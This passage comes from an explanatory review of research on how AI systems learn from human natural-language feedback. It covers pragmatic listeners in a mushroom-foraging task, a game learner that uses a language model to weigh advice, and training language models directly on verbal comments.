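All the programs scored higher with messages from the whole corpus than with recordings of one teacher at a time, and the network improved most, from 25.3 to 47.6. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the network may be vulnerable to individual teachers' habits. If one person always uses an unusual phrase, the network may misread it ten times in a row, whereas ten different people are unlikely to share the habit. The lower score is more relevant to a household robot, which would have to learn from one or two people.

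Part of the improvement comes from a difference between the tests. A program that follows one teacher plays its first level before it has received any messages, and that score counts toward the average. In the test with random messages, the program always receives a message before it plays.

### Treating an instruction as a clue about the horizon

The pragmatic learner uses fixed rules about what speakers usually mean. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues instead derive what a speaker means from a model of the speaker. In the mushroom task, guides tend to name a mushroom when they have few decisions to influence and to describe a feature when they have many, so a listener can treat the kind of message as evidence about how many decisions the guide is trying to influence.

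Their model of the guide has the same form as the choice model for naming a corner:

probability of a message ∝ exp(β × utility)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β is again the speaker's reliability. The utility depends on the weights w, the visible patch s and the horizon H. The listener doesn't know w or H, so it considers every combination:

P(w | s, u) ∝ sum over H of P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

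Here u is the message. A set of weights becomes more probable if a guide with those preferences would have been likely to send u, averaged over the horizons the guide might have had in mind.

The earlier patch with a spotted red, a striped red and a spotted blue mushroom gives an idea of how informative the choice is. Suppose the guide can send only three messages, the listener already knows the weights, and horizons of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely at first. With β at 3, the value that Sumers and colleagues used, the listener's beliefs about the horizon become:

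| Message | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| "Green is +2" | 2% | 34% | 64% |

The listener then uses the probable horizon to decide how far to generalize. If the guide is thinking only of this patch, recommending the spotted red mushroom means that it is probably better than the two beside it. If the guide is thinking of many patches, the recommendation suggests that spotted red mushrooms are good in general. The listener is never certain of the horizon, so the inference is always a matter of degree.

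Sumers and colleagues tested several listeners on the messages from their human guides. They measured the average reward each listener would earn in future patches after one message. Picking at random would earn 0, and a listener with all the correct weights would earn 1.75.

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes messages literally | .79 |
| Assumes one fixed horizon | .83 or .91, depending on the horizon assumed |
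| Receives the true horizon | .93 |
| Infers the horizon | .94 |

The listener that inferred the horizon outperformed the one given the true value by a tiny but consistent margin (p < .001). This can happen because people didn't follow the model exactly. A guide with four patches to think about might still have concentrated on the one in view, and a shorter horizon would then fit the message better than the true one. Only a listener that infers the horizon can adjust to that.

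The improvement over literal reading came mainly from instructions. An instruction read literally doesn't help in most patches, so inference can add a lot. Inference adds less to a description, which already applies more widely.

The listener can also learn less from descriptions because it assumes that guides sometimes exaggerate, so it can't take "spotted is +1" as a fact. Sumers and colleagues conclude that a listener could draw stronger inferences from descriptions if it assumed that guides tell the truth, as the human guides nearly always did.

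In another test, each listener started with what it had learned from the guide's message, then picked 25 mushrooms and learned from their values. The test measured *regret*, the total reward lost by not always picking the best mushroom available. Regret was 12.14 without a message, 10.23 for the listener that took the message literally, and 9.55 for the listener that inferred the horizon. Adding a literal message therefore reduced regret almost three times as much as the further step of inferring the horizon. This time the listener with the true horizon did best, at 9.42, perhaps because it was less uncertain.

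These results come from a cleaner setting than the colored-shapes game, because the listener knew exactly what each message in the menus meant. Sumers and colleagues also chose β to suit the two best listeners on the same human data, which may have slightly improved those listeners' results. Most importantly, the menus contained no praise or criticism, so the method has only been applied to a mixture of two types of feedback. Extending it to praise such as "good job" would require a model of when people praise, and the evidence about that is confusing.

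### How likely is a person to write this?

The mushroom listener can compare all possible messages because there are only 25, whereas ordinary language allows a practically unlimited number. Colas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a language model to model the speaker. Their program played the same video games as their human participants and wrote the advice that one group of participants received.

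The program tries to work out the rules of the game. A *theory*, written T, is a complete guess at those rules: how each color of square behaves, what happens when two colors touch, what earns points, and how a player wins or loses. It takes the form of a short computer program that the learner can run as a game. The learner updates its beliefs using this formula:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

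E stands for everything the learner has experienced in the game, and L for the advice it has received. Each part on the right answers a different question about a theory:

- P(T) is how plausible the theory is in advance. Theories with fewer rules start with higher probabilities.
- P(E | T) is how well it predicts what has happened. The learner repeats its own actions in 20 simulations of the theory and counts how often the observed events occur.
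- P(L | T) is how likely someone who believed the theory would be to write this advice. The learner describes the theory to LLaMA-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asks it to write a message for a future player. It then reads off the probability that the model assigns to the exact words of the human message.

Suppose two theories are the same except that yellow squares kill the player in one and are harmless in the other, and both are equally plausible at first. The advice is to avoid yellow at all costs. If the language model assigns these words 50 times the probability under the deadly theory (an invented number), the probability of that theory rises to 98%. If the player then touches a yellow square and survives, the deadly theory can't explain it, so the harmless theory becomes more probable despite the advice.

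This method doesn't need to sort sentences into types. "Don't touch yellow", "yellow kills you" and "I kept dying on the yellow ones" are an instruction, a rule and a report of experience, but all three are more likely to come from someone who believes yellow is deadly. The method also handles statements about how the world works, which the literal learner could not store.

Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the program can't check them all. It keeps 20 candidates, favors those that fit the evidence, and repeatedly tries changing one rule at a time. The language model also helps with this search by reading the advice and answering multiple-choice questions, such as what happens when the player touches a yellow square. Its answers make the program more likely to try certain changes.

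### What the program gained from advice

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts the program needed from 2.5 to 1.25. Its learning-curve score rose by 0.04 (p = 0.033), compared with 0.12 for people. The program had less room to improve, because without advice it already solved all ten games within ten lives. But it gained 0.088 from messages written by another copy of itself, so that can't fully explain its smaller gain from human advice.

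Colas and colleagues tested whether the human messages were less useful because their writers had learned less about the games. They had the program write its own advice from what the human players had experienced. The program still learned much better from this advice than from the messages people had written (a difference of 0.21), so the problem was mostly in how people expressed what they knew.

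The program's instructions to the language model probably contribute to this. They specify "standardized messages" that state each important interaction in one clear sentence, along with how to win and lose. Few people write like that. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model doesn't represent human speakers accurately, but point out that only the differences between theories matter. A chatty opening does no harm if it is equally unlikely under every theory.

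Missing information may do more harm. If speakers are assumed to mention every important interaction, their silence about a rule counts somewhat against it. This is a problem in games such as Plaque Attack, where human advice was often incomplete. The pragmatic learner in the colored-shapes game has the same weakness, because its −30 rule also assumes that teachers mention everything that matters.

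In another test, Colas and colleagues stopped the language model from suggesting changes to the theories but kept P(L | T). The score fell by 0.058 but was still 0.030 higher than without advice. These figures add up to 0.088, the gain from program-written messages, so they probably refer to that condition. If so, about two-thirds of the benefit came from using the advice to find good theories, and a third from using it to judge them.

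When the same language model played the games directly, with notes and step-by-step reasoning, it never completed more than one level of any game without advice. With human advice, it got past the first level in only three of the ten games. The model dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that much of the program's success came from its other parts, which simulated theories and planned ahead.

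The program could also accumulate knowledge through messages. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten copies, in which each copy had two lives and wrote advice for the next. Performance rose well above the first copy's in every game that the first copy hadn't already mastered. In two games, later copies sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Plaque Attack, for instance, can be won in two ways, and a message that describes one may keep the next player from discovering the other.

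### Strategies, analogies and feelings

Colas and colleagues identify three kinds of human remark that the program had trouble using: strategies, analogies and expressions of emotion. They don't measure how much each kind contributed to the program's difficulties, but the design suggests a different reason why each was hard to use.

"Take time to look for safe patterns" is advice about how to play, but a theory contains only the rules of the game. The advice is about equally likely whichever rules are true, so it barely changes the program's beliefs. A person can follow it by waiting before moving, without learning any new rule. To do the same, the program would need a way for language to influence its planning directly. Colas and colleagues suggest that future versions could infer extra goals or strategies from such advice.

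"Orange is like terminator" contains information about the rules. Anyone who knows the films will expect orange to chase the player and be hard to stop, and a language model could make the same connection. But for the multiple-choice questions, the model is instructed to use only what the message states explicitly and to answer "I don't know" if anything is ambiguous. This prevents wild guesses but also discards most of what an analogy conveys. The analogy can still affect P(L | T), but only if one of the 20 candidate theories already has orange behaving that way.

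When a player writes that they were left very confused, people can take this as a reason to trust the rest of the message less. The formula has no term for the writer's reliability, so it gives a confused player's statement that blue goes into orange as much weight as a confident expert's.

This also makes the program vulnerable to false advice. Like the human reader, it followed the false warning in Avoid George and stayed away from the green squares for three attempts, so it gained no experience that could outweigh the advice. Colas and colleagues think learners will need to judge how reliable advice is and adjust their exploration accordingly.

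### Training on the comments themselves

More recent work often applies verbal feedback to language models instead of game players. The feedback is then a comment on the model's answer to a question, and it may be mixed, such as "good start, but the code can be more efficient". *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* proposes keeping such comments as text. During training, the comment is placed before the question, and the model learns to produce the answer that received that comment. Afterwards, a user can put a favorable comment before a new question to try to get an answer that would deserve it.

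This method can use a mixed comment without reducing it to one number. "Correct but too long" and "short but full of mistakes" might both receive a middling score, but the model learns to associate each comment's words with a different kind of answer. The model also learns from bad answers, because they show it what kind of answer earns criticism. After training, its accuracy on a set of 500 math problems was 68.5% when it was prompted with a favorable comment and 17.1% when it was prompted with a harsh one.

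On five math tests, this training raised the average accuracy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 27.0% to 28.8%. In a further stage, the model repeatedly answered questions with favorable comments placed before them, then trained on new comments about those answers. This raised its accuracy to 38.7%. GRPO, a widely used method that learns from numerical scores, reached 38.4% with scores from the same source. Keeping the words worked about as well as converting them into numbers, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra information in the words made the model better at math.

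The method failed when the comments were about length. The model gave concise answers, received praise for being concise, and made its next answers even shorter, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved the problem. A human teacher who praises brevity presumably wants it only up to a point, but the comment doesn't specify a limit.

This work tests only part of the problem that the teaching corpora present. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments, including those in the style of ordinary users. The casual comments were less useful than ones in the style of a professional reviewer (32.8% against 35.3% in a smaller version of the experiment), but still much better than no training. The comments mostly evaluated finished answers, so they mixed good and bad points rather than praise, instructions and general preferences. The trained model also learned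 what makes answers good in general, while a household robot has to learn what one person wants.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and classifies methods by when the feedback takes effect: when someone defines the task, while the agent is working on it, or during later training. The same comment can have very different effects at different stages. If an agent uses "try dividing by 2, not 4" to fix its current answer, the effect ends with that answer unless the agent stores the comment in memory. If the comment becomes training data, it can change how the model answers other questions.

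The survey also describes methods ranging from those that keep the full comment to those that reduce it to a single number. Tayal and colleagues warn that models that keep the most information may learn to follow wrong comments as they learn to respond closely to comments in general. They recommend recording where feedback comes from, so that an agent can decide how far to trust it. This would help against deliberate manipulation, but less with the player who warned others about the green squares, because that player was trying to help.

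The colored-shapes corpus would allow a stricter test of current language models, because each message comes with the teacher's reward function. A model could estimate the value of each kind of object from the message, the robot's haul and the contents of the four corners. Researchers could then use those estimates to play the same 100 levels and compare the scores for each type of feedback directly with the 2021 results. The corpus has been public for years, so a model may have seen it in training, but researchers could change the colors and shapes in each episode to make memorized answers useless.
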